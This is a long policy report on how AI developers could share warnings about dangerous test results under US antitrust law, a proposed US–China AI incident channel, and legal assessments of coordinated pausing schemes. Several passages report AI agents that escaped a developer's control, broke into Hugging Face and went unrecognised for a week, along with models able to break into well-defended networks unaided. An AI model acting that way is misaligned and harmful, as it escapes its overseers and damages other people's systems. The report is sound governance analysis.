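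Much of this comes from people who want the law changed or clarified. The Just Security article is by people who developed a legislative proposal and advised the sponsors of the bill in Congress that would protect such cooperation. Meserole said he wasn't there to advocate particular policies, but he asked for clear guidance on antitrust. Companies also rarely publish their lawyers' advice, so outsiders can't check whether the lawyers said no or the companies had other reasons to hold back.

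Developers may also have reasons other than antitrust not to share warnings. A list of suspicious accounts can reveal who a company's customers are and how they use its models. A description of how an attacker got in may reveal weaknesses in the company's security. Prompts can contain customers' private data, which the company may have promised not to share. And if Anthropic becomes better than Google at blocking distillation, the distillers may move to Google, which would not necessarily hurt Anthropic. The Just Security article acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation, but calls antitrust fears a central factor.

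Companies can also do some things without an agreement with their rivals. At the same hearing, Sandra Joyce of Google said the company had taken down a network called IPIDEA in January, disrupting more than 500 groups. She said the groups had been using it for distillation and to hide where they were connecting from.

By September 2026, OpenAI was describing the legal problem as smaller. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, also argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Neither Lehane nor Miller was talking specifically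 about distillation, so Meserole's account could still be accurate. But antitrust law can't be a complete barrier if three leading developers can work on safety together for weeks without a waiver.

Chinese developers are using distillation to copy the models of several Forum members, and all the members would gain from stopping it. Rivalry should therefore hinder cooperation less here than on other issues, so the members' failure even to discuss countermeasures makes the antitrust explanation more believable. Their common interest also makes the lawyers' caution more reasonable, because American companies that act together against cheaper foreign competitors could look rather like a cartel, even if their concern about security is genuine.

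A's case is different because a warning mostly helps B and reduces A's lead. OpenAI's apparent silence toward its rivals after the July break-in may be a better guide. OpenAI may have warned them confidentially through the Forum. If it didn't, embarrassment, uncertainty about the facts or fear of lawsuits would probably explain the silence better than antitrust law.

Antitrust fears probably kept members from discussing joint action against distillation. There is much less evidence that these fears keep one developer from telling another about a dangerous test result. Clearer law would help more where companies want to act together than where a company doesn't want to help a rival.

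### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more direct exchange in 2025 by running safety tests on each other's models. Developers design their tests around the problems they expect, so a rival's tests may find others they missed. Testing a model also requires less trust than accepting a written warning, because the tester sees the model's behavior for itself.

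But the two companies tested only publicly available models. Felstead suggests they may have feared that including unreleased models would attract regulators' attention. That is possible, but commercial reasons could also explain the choice. An unreleased model is one of a developer's most valuable secrets, and a competitor who used it for a week would learn a great deal about what the developer will sell next.

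Anthropic later gave early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all develop their own models. They received it only to fix flaws in software, but the example suggests that antitrust law doesn't rule out sharing an unreleased model with a rival for a defined safety purpose.

If A's staff could test B's model only after its release, the test would come too late, because B's users would already have the model.

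### Faster routes

The simplest improvement would be a direct line between developers' heads of safety, sometimes called a lab-to-lab hotline. Two published proposals come close to this, though neither uses the word "hotline". Felstead proposes "incident sharing" between developers, which he describes as "disclosure of safety incidents and near misses". The Just Security article proposes that lawyers be able to authorize technical researchers to "reach out directly to counterparts at other companies". Neither proposal specifies who would answer the call or how soon they would have to act, and the Paris Declaration doesn't either.

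Such a line would be cheap to set up. Each developer could name two people who can receive a warning at any hour and have the authority to order a test. Lawyers could approve a standard form in advance, so that engineers wouldn't have to wait for a new review each time. The lawyers could also ban any discussion of prices, customers or release plans on the line and keep a record of each call. The record would help prove that the companies had discussed only the danger, although plaintiffs might also quote it against them.

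The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a broader channel, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center under the Department of Homeland Security. It would pass information about AI security threats to operators of essential services. Companies in banking, electricity and other industries already use similar centers to warn one another about cyberattacks.

The AI center does not seem to have opened by June 2026. When Meserole told the House subcommittee which channels already existed, he listed developers' agreements with government agencies, the Forum's own system and the centers that serve other industries, but no AI center. The vulnerability clearinghouse in Trump's June order would do some of the same work.

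The center could warn hospitals and power companies that models can now break into well-defended networks, so that they could strengthen their defenses, while a hotline would reach B, the company about to release such a model. A would ideally use both, because a hospital's network would still be vulnerable even if B decided to test its model.

### What A can tell B

Suppose A and B are Forum members, and A's security team writes an honest first draft of a warning. The draft describes the test and the result, names the training method that probably caused the jump, says that A will hold its model until March, and asks B to wait as well. The table shows how A's lawyers would probably revise the draft.

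| In A's draft | After legal review | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model broke into a copy of a well-defended network without human help | Stays | It is a capability of concern, and B needs to know |
| Instructions for running the test | Stay, but go only to B's security team | B can use them to check its own model |
| Safeguards that reduced the danger | Mostly stay | B can use them, though some may be trade secrets |
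| The training method | Removed, or cut to a hint | It could help B build a stronger model |
| The model's size and computing costs | Removed | B doesn't need them to run the test |
| A's plan to wait until March | Removed | A release date is a competitive term |
| A request that B wait too | Removed | B could accept it, and the two would have an agreement |

The training method is the difficult item. A suspects that B's model has the same ability partly because B's researchers have published on that method. If A leaves the method out, B may assume the result is peculiar to A and put off running the test. A could write, "Please test any model trained with the method in your recent paper." That would make the danger clear but also tell B which method A had been using. Many lawyers would remove the sentence to protect the trade secret, even if they saw no antitrust problem with it.

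B also needs to be careful, and its safest reply is to acknowledge the warning and ask technical questions about the test. If B's head of safety writes back that B will now wait until April and asks about A's plans, A should not answer that question. Lawyers will also be strict about casual public remarks. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements.

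If A's lawyers had already approved a form for the warning, A could send it the day after confirming the result. B would then have almost five weeks before its planned release, and it needs four. If the lawyers had to start from scratch and took ten days, B would have less than four weeks left.

If B were SpaceXAI or a startup, A could still send the same message, because antitrust law doesn't treat Forum members differently from other companies. But B would not have promised to keep the information confidential or to use it only for safety. A would have to negotiate those terms first, send a vaguer warning, or ask CAISI to contact B. CAISI has an agreement with SpaceXAI, so it would know whom to call there, but it may have no contact at a startup.

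## The US–China channel for AI incidents

A Chinese developer, here called developer C, could also train a model with the same dangerous ability as A's. That might take C several months, since the best Chinese open-weight models trail closed ones by about that much in cyber abilities. The Frontier Model Forum has no Chinese members, so A can't warn C under the Forum's agreement. In September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but each gave it only one sentence in its official announcement.

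### Written statements and officials' remarks

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and left chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Xi Jinping began a state visit to Washington three days later. Afterwards the White House announced that the countries had "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence". China's version, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), is almost identical but uses "AI". Both governments also announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange due by the end of November.

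Neither text gives a date for opening the channel. The Chinese text contains a separate promise of a memorandum between the two militaries on crisis communication, but does not connect it to AI.

*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the US and China to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That could help C, which might learn how to test for A's result without hearing about the result itself.

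Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's written account of the meeting includes a pledge of more cooperation on AI, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). It also includes a call to keep AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Trump said he and Xi had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details.

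Bessent went further and said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement after the talks mentioned this. Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 affirmation by Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. As of early December, there was no public sign that the incident channel had opened.

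### Who would answer, and about what

Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led the September talks on AI as part of the two countries' regular trade negotiations, according to China Daily's *Consensus reached on key issues* (2026). They may therefore oversee the channel too. But two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

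Diplomats and security officials led an earlier AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. It did not continue after the US administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The trade negotiators talk often, and in May Fudan University gave this as a practical reason for using them.

However, a trade dispute could close the channel. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government expanded its efforts to keep advanced technology from China with new restrictions that Bessent's department had helped draft. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The current trade truce also needs to be extended by 10 January. An official in Beijing could easily show displeasure by refusing calls from the Treasury, including calls about AI.

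Elmgren and Koh, of the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggested different hosts in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written before the September agreement. In their plan, the State Department would run the American end with technical help from CAISI. China's foreign ministry would run the other end with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main AI regulator. This arrangement seems better suited to the job because CAISI and the CAC already deal with developers and have staff who could understand a technical warning.

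What counts as an incident is also unclear, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Elmgren and Koh propose a narrow definition: a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behavior endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. The theft and worldwide spread of a frontier model's weights would qualify. The Hugging Face break-in probably would not, since one company contained it. A's test result clearly would not, because nothing has happened outside A's laboratory.

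The September announcements don't mention companies, so A would presumably have to go through the US government. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose including industry representatives in some of the dialogue's working groups. That would help companies shape the rules, but it wouldn't let A's engineers send an alert.

A could also write to C directly. However, US export rules can treat sending technical details to a foreign company as an export, and A's lawyers will remember how those rules affected Fable. The rules generally exempt published information, so a public warning would be legally safer than a private one, but attackers could read it too.

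### What Chinese developers must tell their own government

The Chinese government can warn the US government only about dangers it knows of. Chinese law requires some cyber incidents to be reported very quickly, but it has no clear requirement to report dangerous test results.

China's shortest reporting deadlines are in its national rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a sufficiently serious incident, and most other companies have four. An incident qualifies if, for example, it leaks the personal data of more than a million people. A company that does not yet know the cause can report the basic facts first and add the rest later. California, by comparison, allows 15 days.

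These rules seem to apply mainly to the organization whose network suffers the incident. If C's agents escaped and broke into a Chinese hospital, the hospital would have to report the attack within hours. C's duty to report would be less clear, especially if its systems were working normally and it hadn't noticed the escape.

China's rules for generative AI services, in force since 2023, require providers to report illegal content and users who break the law with their models. But the rules cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't apply to a model still in testing. Many public services must also pass a security assessment, overseen by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), before they launch. Much of that assessment concerns forbidden content, and it might not reveal whether a model can break into networks.

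Another rule, from 2021, could stop a warning. It requires companies to report security flaws in their own software and network products to the industry ministry within two days, and it forbids anyone to give details of an unpublished flaw to any foreigner except the maker of the affected product. Suppose C's model, like Mythos, found a serious flaw in an American web browser. C could give the details to the browser's maker but not to A or CAISI, even if they needed to know that the model had found it.

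Chinese leaders take AI accidents seriously. Elmgren and Koh point out that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and that Xi has expressed concern about losing control of technology. But they describe incident reporting in both countries as underdeveloped, and US federal officials currently depend mostly on what developers volunteer. Both governments may therefore have little to send each other at first.

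### From developer A to developer C

Suppose A wants C to know about its test result and the channel is open. The warning has to get through six steps and could stop at any of them.

| Step | Who decides | What could stop the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A tells CAISI | A | No US law requires A to report the result, and A may fear restrictions on its model |
| 2. CAISI passes it to the office that runs the channel | CAISI | CAISI may doubt the result or have no instructions for sharing it |
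| 3. The US government agrees to tell China | The White House and security agencies | They may want to keep the ability secret |
| 4. China accepts the message | The Chinese office at the other end | It may be refusing contact because of a political dispute |
| 5. Chinese officials pass it to C | The CAC or another agency | They may suspect a trick, or keep the information for their own security services |
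| 6. C tests its model and adds safeguards | C | It may be unable to repeat the test, or may want the ability |

Even if the warning had an 80 percent chance of getting through each step, it would reach the end only about a quarter of the time. The 80 percent figure is invented, and the third step is probably much harder than the others. In June, the Commerce Department cut off every foreign national from Anthropic's best models over a jailbreak. The same government would be unlikely to volunteer to China that an American model could now break into well-defended networks.

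Delay matters less here than it did with developer B. If C is several months behind A, a warning that takes three weeks to arrive could still be useful. Delay matters more after an accident, because escaped agents can do a lot of damage in three weeks.

Relaying the warning through governments has the legal advantage that A and C would never discuss their plans with each other, so the message itself would give an antitrust plaintiff little evidence of an agreement.

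### Moscow in 1963, Beijing in 2023

The best-known line of this kind is the hotline between Washington and Moscow, set up in 1963 after messages had taken hours to get through during the Cuban Missile Crisis. It was a teletype link, so each side sent written messages in its own language and the other had time to translate them. War on the Rocks reports that the two governments used it dozens of times and that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called it "invaluable in major crises" in 1983.

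One hotline exchange resembles how an AI channel would be used. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, by mistake. The United States sent aircraft toward the ship, and Soviet commanders might have thought the planes were joining the war. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the planes were only going to investigate. Kosygin replied that he had passed the message to Egypt's president.

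The 1963 hotline between the US and the Soviet Union didn't oblige either side to send anything. In 1971, the two governments agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of war. The US and China have so far agreed only to the equivalent of the 1963 hotline.

China and the United States already have emergency lines, including one between their leaders and one between their militaries, but the record is poor. On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon asked for a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, and China refused. Later that week, China's defense ministry said the American use of force had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The two countries'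 defense chiefs held no substantive talks until April 2024. Elmgren and Koh add that American calls also went unanswered after the 1999 bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade and the 2001 collision between a Chinese fighter and a US surveillance plane.

China could have taken Austin's call in 2023 but chose not to, so a better connection wouldn't have helped, though a written alert might have. A conversation needs the other side's agreement, and the military line even requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call. A written alert, like Johnson's message in 1967, can be useful even if the recipient is too angry to reply.

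### Accidents are easier to share than abilities

The strongest argument for the channel is that an accident could look like an attack. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese cloud provider instead, Chinese investigators would have found hundreds of AI agents attacking from an American company's systems and might reasonably have suspected the US government. The US could have sent a short alert explaining that the attack was unintended, which internet addresses it came from, and when OpenAI expected to shut the agents down. China couldn't have immediately verified that the attack was unintended, but it could have seen whether the attack stopped on time.

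But OpenAI took a week after the attack to recognize the agents as its own. Until then, the US government would have had nothing to send, unless a question from Beijing had prompted OpenAI to check. Elmgren and Koh would keep attribution (working out who is responsible for an attack) off the channel to avoid political arguments. That is sensible when one government is accusing the other, but it would be a mistake to stop either government from asking whether a company recognizes some agents.

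The main objection is that a warning also reveals what a country's models can do. An accident alert can leave most of that out, because the victim mainly needs to know what to block, but a warning about A's result has to describe the ability itself. C would learn that such a model is possible, and Chinese intelligence services would learn which company to spy on. American models are ahead for now, so the US would give away more through such warnings than it received. Elmgren and Koh want a channel that gives neither side an advantage, which is much easier to achieve for accidents than for results like A's.

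A channel could also make some crises worse. A government that hears nothing over it during an attack may take the silence as a sign that the attack was deliberate, when the other side may not know about it yet. Regular use would reduce that risk, because officials would learn how quickly their counterparts usually discover incidents. The operators of the Moscow hotline tested it every hour, and Elmgren and Koh recommend routine exchanges between emergencies.

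On balance, the channel is worth opening for accidents, since sending an alert takes little effort and mistaking an accident for an attack could be very dangerous. The channel is much less useful to A. If A wants C to test its next model, a carefully worded public statement is more likely to reach C than a message that needs approval from two rival governments.

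## A scheme for pausing together, and how antitrust law would judge it

Most of the channels open to A leave B free to read the test result, decide that A is exaggerating, and release its model on schedule. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), the AI governance researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a stronger arrangement. If one developer's model failed a safety test, the others would be told and would also stop work on similar models.

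Whether American competitors could legally do this depends on how they set it up. Felstead (2025) assessed each version of the scheme under Section 1 in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. He returned to the subject in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), after Anthropic publicly raised the idea of a joint pause.

### From a failed test to a restart

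The scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models and holds back related research.
3. The other developers receive notice of the failure. They also stop developing and deploying similar models, and hold back related research.
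4. During the pause, researchers study the dangerous ability and put safeguards in place.
5. Developers restart only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

If A's break-in counted as a failed test, A would have to stop training its model, and B would have to stop work on any similar one. B's model is probably similar enough, given its scale and the training method that B's researchers have described. B would probably miss its release date, and its researchers couldn't publish a follow-up paper on the method. A court might care that B would be holding back its product because of a defect in A's, before anyone had tested B's model.

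The scheme's effect depends heavily on how it defines "similar". If it means models trained by the same method, B might avoid the pause by changing its method slightly. If it means models of comparable size, one failed test could stop every leading developer at once. Stopping them all would be safer if the danger is widespread, but it would keep more products off the market.

### Four versions

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways of getting developers to pause. The table gives Felstead's view of each.

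| Version | What would make B stop | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | B's own decision, under public pressure | Little |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with A and the other developers | Considerable, and possibly illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | B's contract with an auditor that also tests A's models | Lower than for a direct agreement, but still real |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None for complying |

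Under voluntary pausing, no developer commits to anything and no law obliges it to stop. Section 1 covers only agreements, so a developer that decides on its own to stop is fairly safe, even if it does so because it saw a competitor stop. Felstead cites the 2007 Supreme Court case *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* for the point that competitors can watch and follow one another without breaking Section 1. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), even the subscribers who sued four developers in September 2026 don't object to a company slowing down by itself.

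However, public pressure has a poor record. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling on all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but Felstead notes that no developer paused, probably because none could be confident that the others would follow.

A pausing agreement is meant to provide that confidence. Each developer promises by contract to have a third party test its models, to tell the others if a model fails, and to stop certain research and development until the danger is under control. Felstead thinks a court could well treat this as an agreement to limit output, which is usually illegal per se.

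With a mutual auditor, A and B each sign a separate contract with the same outside tester rather than with each other. Each promises to pause if its own model fails or if the auditor reports that another developer's model has failed. An independent auditor and objective tests would help the developers argue for the rule of reason. But a failure by A's model would still keep B's product off the market, as it would under a direct agreement. Separate contracts also do little to hide an agreement between the developers if each signs because it knows the others are signing.

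OpenAI's charter contains a promise that could begin as one of these versions and turn into another. The company commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. OpenAI could stop competing on its own. But Felstead points out that it would presumably need the other developer's consent to start assisting, and the charter says OpenAI will work out the details in "case-by-case agreements". The two companies might then have an agreement to restrict output. The charter doesn't define a safety-conscious project or say how close the project must be, so the clause may never be used.

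*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's statement of 4 June 2026, discussed the possibility that AI systems will design their own successors and said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing down. If developers had a way to verify one another's pauses, Anthropic wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. (The date is from Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.)

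Anthropic stated an expectation rather than a promise, and attached a large condition to it. It wanted several well-resourced developers in more than one country "agreeing to stop under the same conditions", with rules on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. It thought a single company's pause would accomplish much less, because another company would take the lead. But unless a law requires the pause, a company pausing alone carries the least legal risk.

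### Television rights and smog devices

When competitors agree to supply less, customers usually pay more or get something worse. The U.S. Supreme Court considered such an agreement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). The NCAA, which governs college sports in the United States, had a television plan that allowed each football team at most six appearances in two years and barred colleges from selling their games outside the plan. The Court found that this placed "an artificial limit on the quantity of televised football". It added that agreements among competitors to fix prices or limit output are ordinarily illegal per se, because they are so likely to harm competition.

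A joint pause would have a similar effect on the supply of AI models. If A and B agree to wait until March, customers go without two new models, and neither company has to worry about losing customers to the other in the meantime. That worry normally makes a company hurry, so the agreement removes some of the competitive pressure that antitrust law exists to protect.

The NCAA avoided the per se rule because football teams must agree on rules, such as the number of players, before they can sell a game at all. The Court instead examined the television plan under the rule of reason, and the NCAA still lost. AI developers would struggle to make the same argument, because A and B don't need each other's agreement to build a model.

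One passage in the opinion is more helpful to them. The Court accepted that if a single college adopted certain restrictions, such as not paying its athletes, it might soon be unable to compete on the field, so the restrictions could survive only by mutual agreement. A developer that pauses alone has much the same problem. But the Court favored those restrictions because they preserved a distinct product, amateur college football, whereas a pause would take a product away, at least for a while. The passage also carries less weight now, because in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021) the Court declined to treat it as binding.

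Developers could also argue that AI is too new for the per se rule. Felstead suggests that courts may decline to apply the rule where they have little experience with the type of arrangement. The NCAA opinion gives this argument only limited support. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote that its decision did not rest on inexperience, and explained in a footnote that courts can generally condemn price and output limits without studying the industry's special features. In another footnote, it added that good motives do not justify an agreement that harms competition.

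A case about cars is closer to A and B's situation because it involved a delayed technology. In the late 1960s, the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring over devices to reduce air pollution. It alleged that they could have installed one type a year earlier but had "agreed among themselves on a delay", as Time put it. The carmakers settled. A modified version of the resulting court order, on the department's website, bars them from conspiring to limit the development of such devices and from agreeing to delay installing them.

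Because the case settled, no court decided whether the alleged delay was illegal. A judge would surely notice that the carmakers were holding back something that protected the public, whereas A and B would be holding back something that might endanger it. But the complaint about competition is the same in both cases, since each company could take its time knowing that its rivals would be equally late.

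### The engineers' safety defense

A and B would answer that they had stopped to protect the public. An association of engineers tried that argument in the 1970s. Its code of ethics barred members from discussing prices with a potential customer until the customer had chosen an engineer. The association said price competition would produce inferior work and endanger public safety.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Even under the rule of reason, the association couldn't defend its rule by arguing that competition itself was the problem, and the Court gave engineers no exception for working on projects that affect public safety.

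The lower court found the rule illegal without deciding whether price competition would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court agreed. A could therefore bring excellent evidence that its model can break into a hospital's network, and the judge might consider it irrelevant.

A common argument for pausing AI is that competition pushes developers to cut corners on safety, so everyone would be better off if they slowed down together. That may well be true, but the argument has the same weakness as the engineers' because it also depends on competition being harmful.

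A and B would have a better chance arguing that a particular model is unfit for sale because it fails a particular test than arguing that the whole industry is moving too fast. The engineers' rule was extremely broad, covering both simple and complicated projects and both experienced and inexperienced customers. The Court said that ethical rules can sometimes promote competition, and that the association could ask the lower court to allow a rule aimed more closely at deceptively low bids. Even with a narrower argument, A and B would need to show some benefit to competition.

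### A credible pause is easy to prove

Companies that fix prices usually try to hide it, so a plaintiff may have to infer an agreement from indirect evidence. Developers that wanted a credible pause would have to agree openly. The features that would make a pause work would also establish an agreement and its terms, a problem Felstead calls the "real quagmire."

Suppose A and B adopt the full scheme and a customer later sues them. The signed commitment shows that they agreed, and A's notice of the failed test shows when B's duty to stop began. If B sent A or an auditor regular evidence that its training had stopped, those records show that B complied and that A was checking. If the contract also makes a developer pay a penalty for restarting early, the arrangement would be hard to describe as a loose understanding.

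Penalties also counted against the NCAA. It had threatened to discipline colleges that went along with a separate NBC television contract, and the sanctions would have reached beyond their football programs. The trial court described the NCAA's television controls as those of a "classic cartel", noting that it could punish members who strayed from their quotas.

A and B could leave some of these features out, but they would gain little legally. An informal promise over the phone is still an agreement, and it would be much easier for B to break. Secrecy would make things worse, because the companies would look as if they had something to hide.

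Some of the same features could help the developers once the court moved on to whether the agreement was reasonable. A published trigger, an independent auditor and a fixed end date would suggest that the developers were pausing to address a specific danger rather than to compete less.

### Could a narrow pause survive?

The best argument that a joint pause could be legal starts from safety standards. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, has little faith in a naked agreement among developers to restrain innovation, meaning one with no purpose beyond the restraint itself. He argues that profit-maximizing companies would choose the amount of innovation that suited them, which would probably be too little. He adds that a sufficiently powerful threat might overcome the courts' usual resistance to such agreements, but he prefers a different approach.

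That approach is a standard-setting organization, a body that writes common technical rules for an industry. The United States has about 600 private ones, some with government members, and their rules cover things like electrical equipment and building materials. Courts judge genuine standard-setting under the rule of reason. In a case about commercial refrigerators, an appeals court upheld construction standards that manufacturers could follow before putting their products on sale. The court said a challenger would have to show discrimination or conduct that was "manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable". Hovenkamp says members of such an organization may agree not to deploy or use a product it has identified as unsafe.

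Developers could base a narrow pause on a test of whether a model can break into well-defended networks unaided. An organization with many outside members would publish the test, and each developer would promise to run it on its own models and hold back any model that failed until it passed. No one would discuss release dates. A developer whose model failed would keep it off the market for the same reason a manufacturer keeps back a refrigerator that doesn't meet the standard.

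In the third step of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, B stops because A's model failed. The important change under a product standard is that B would respond to A's failure by testing its own model, and would stop only if that model failed too. B could keep working in the meantime, which makes the pause weaker. But the change would remove Felstead's main worry about the mutual auditor, which was that A's failure would suppress B's output.

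Developers could also argue that a trusted safety standard would help competition. Customers can't easily tell whether a model is safe, so a standard would let them compare products and might make them more willing to buy from a small company they had never heard of. A court can weigh this benefit under *Professional Engineers*, because the argument doesn't depend on competition being harmful.

Many antitrust experts seem comfortable with some kind of safety cooperation. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main US business lobby, put the question to a group of them. Most opposed a special exemption, several thought the rule of reason was adequate, and several wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. But one objected that courts should not balance competitive harm against safety at all, and that *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids it. Another pointed to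 a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that harm competition.

Hovenkamp gives the example of companies that made steel electrical conduit, the tubing that holds wires. They once organized votes inside a fire-safety body to keep out plastic conduit, whatever its merits. The largest AI developers could similarly write a test that their own models pass and a smaller company's model fails. The Frontier Model Forum would therefore be a poor choice to write the test, because its only members are those developers.

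The argument from standards is fairly convincing for a rule about releasing models but weaker for a pause in training or research, which Alaga and Schuett's scheme also includes. The refrigerator standards limited what companies could sell, whereas a research pause would stop them from finding out what they could build and from doing work that might lead to a safer product. The Institute for Law & AI's *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* notes that joint refusals to produce certain products are usually illegal per se, although some self-regulation by professions such as engineering can qualify for the rule of reason.

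The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a federal law, guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and it lets companies that notify the government limit any damages to the actual loss. A and B could probably use it to design a test together. But the law excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of members' products, so Felstead thinks it may not cover a pause.

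Even if the developers won under the rule of reason, the case could take years. If they lost and customers proved that the pause had cost them $100 million, treble damages would come to $300 million. Felstead adds that state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government decides not to. Several states have said they prefer the rule of reason for collaborations that are more than naked restraints, according to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*. That is mildly encouraging for developers that agree on a release standard, but of little help to those that have promised each other to stop.

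Courts would probably judge a narrow release standard under the rule of reason, and it could well survive. An agreement under which every developer stops because one model failed would be much less likely to survive, however sincere the developers were. General counsel who had to approve it within a week would have good reason to refuse.

### A pause required by law

A legal requirement avoids most of these problems. If Congress ordered developers to stop work on a model that crossed a set capability threshold, A and B would stop because they had to. Felstead writes that compliance with such a mandate is "plainly not a conspiracy among competitors". The two companies would not need to exchange promises, and the government could check that both had stopped, so the pause would be credible without producing evidence against them.

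The statute could also cover developers that would never have signed a contract. A regulator that can block individual models, as in the three proposals before Congress, could do part of this by hearing from A and then ordering B to hold its release.

But some antitrust risk would remain, because the protection covers only what the law requires. If the law let both companies restart in January and they agreed to wait until March, the extra two months would be their own agreement. The same would be true if the law required a pause only over cyber abilities and the companies agreed to pause over biological ones too.

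An official's request also differs from a legal order. If a White House adviser asks A and B separately to wait and each decides alone to do so, they have no agreement with each other. If the adviser brings them together and they settle on a date, they may have an agreement, and the adviser's presence might not protect them. A statute would need to specify who can order a pause and when it ends. Felstead considers a mandatory pause the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

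### A warning with and without a promise

The same test result can carry very different legal risks depending on what else A and B have said or signed. The table applies the analysis to six possibilities.

| What A or someone else does | What B does | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| A sends B only the test result | Tests its own model and decides alone to delay it | Low |
| A sends the result and mentions that it has stopped work | Stops too, without replying | Moderate, because the message could look like an invitation |
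| A offers to stop if B does | Accepts, or says nothing and stops | High |
| A sends the result under a contract that requires both to stop | Stops, as the contract requires | High |
| An independent standards body finds that B's model fails its published test | Holds the model back, as all members have promised to do | Uncertain, but much better than for a direct promise |
| A regulator orders both companies to stop | Obeys | Very low |

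A could send B the same document in the first and fourth rows. In the first row, the document is a warning, and B can respond however it likes. In the fourth, it starts a joint halt that the two companies have already agreed on, so a plaintiff could argue that sending it put an illegal agreement into effect.

A pausing agreement could therefore slow warnings. A's lawyers might approve a bare warning in a day, but they would examine one that automatically stopped a competitor's work much more closely. A's executives would hesitate too, since reporting a doubtful result could pause work across most of the industry, including at A. Developers that want both warnings and pauses would be wise to keep them in separate arrangements, so that if a court struck down the promise to pause, they would still feel safe sharing test results.

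A bare warning is still the best choice for A. If B's own test went badly, B would have strong reasons to wait, including the risk of lawsuits if its model attacked someone. But B would have to decide whether to delay its release without knowing whether A had delayed its own.

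## The September 2026 call to slow down, and the subscribers' lawsuit

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay that the leading developers slow down together. The heads of three competitors endorsed the essay the same day. Six days later, four customers of the companies sued.

### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was his alarm at the agents that broke into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

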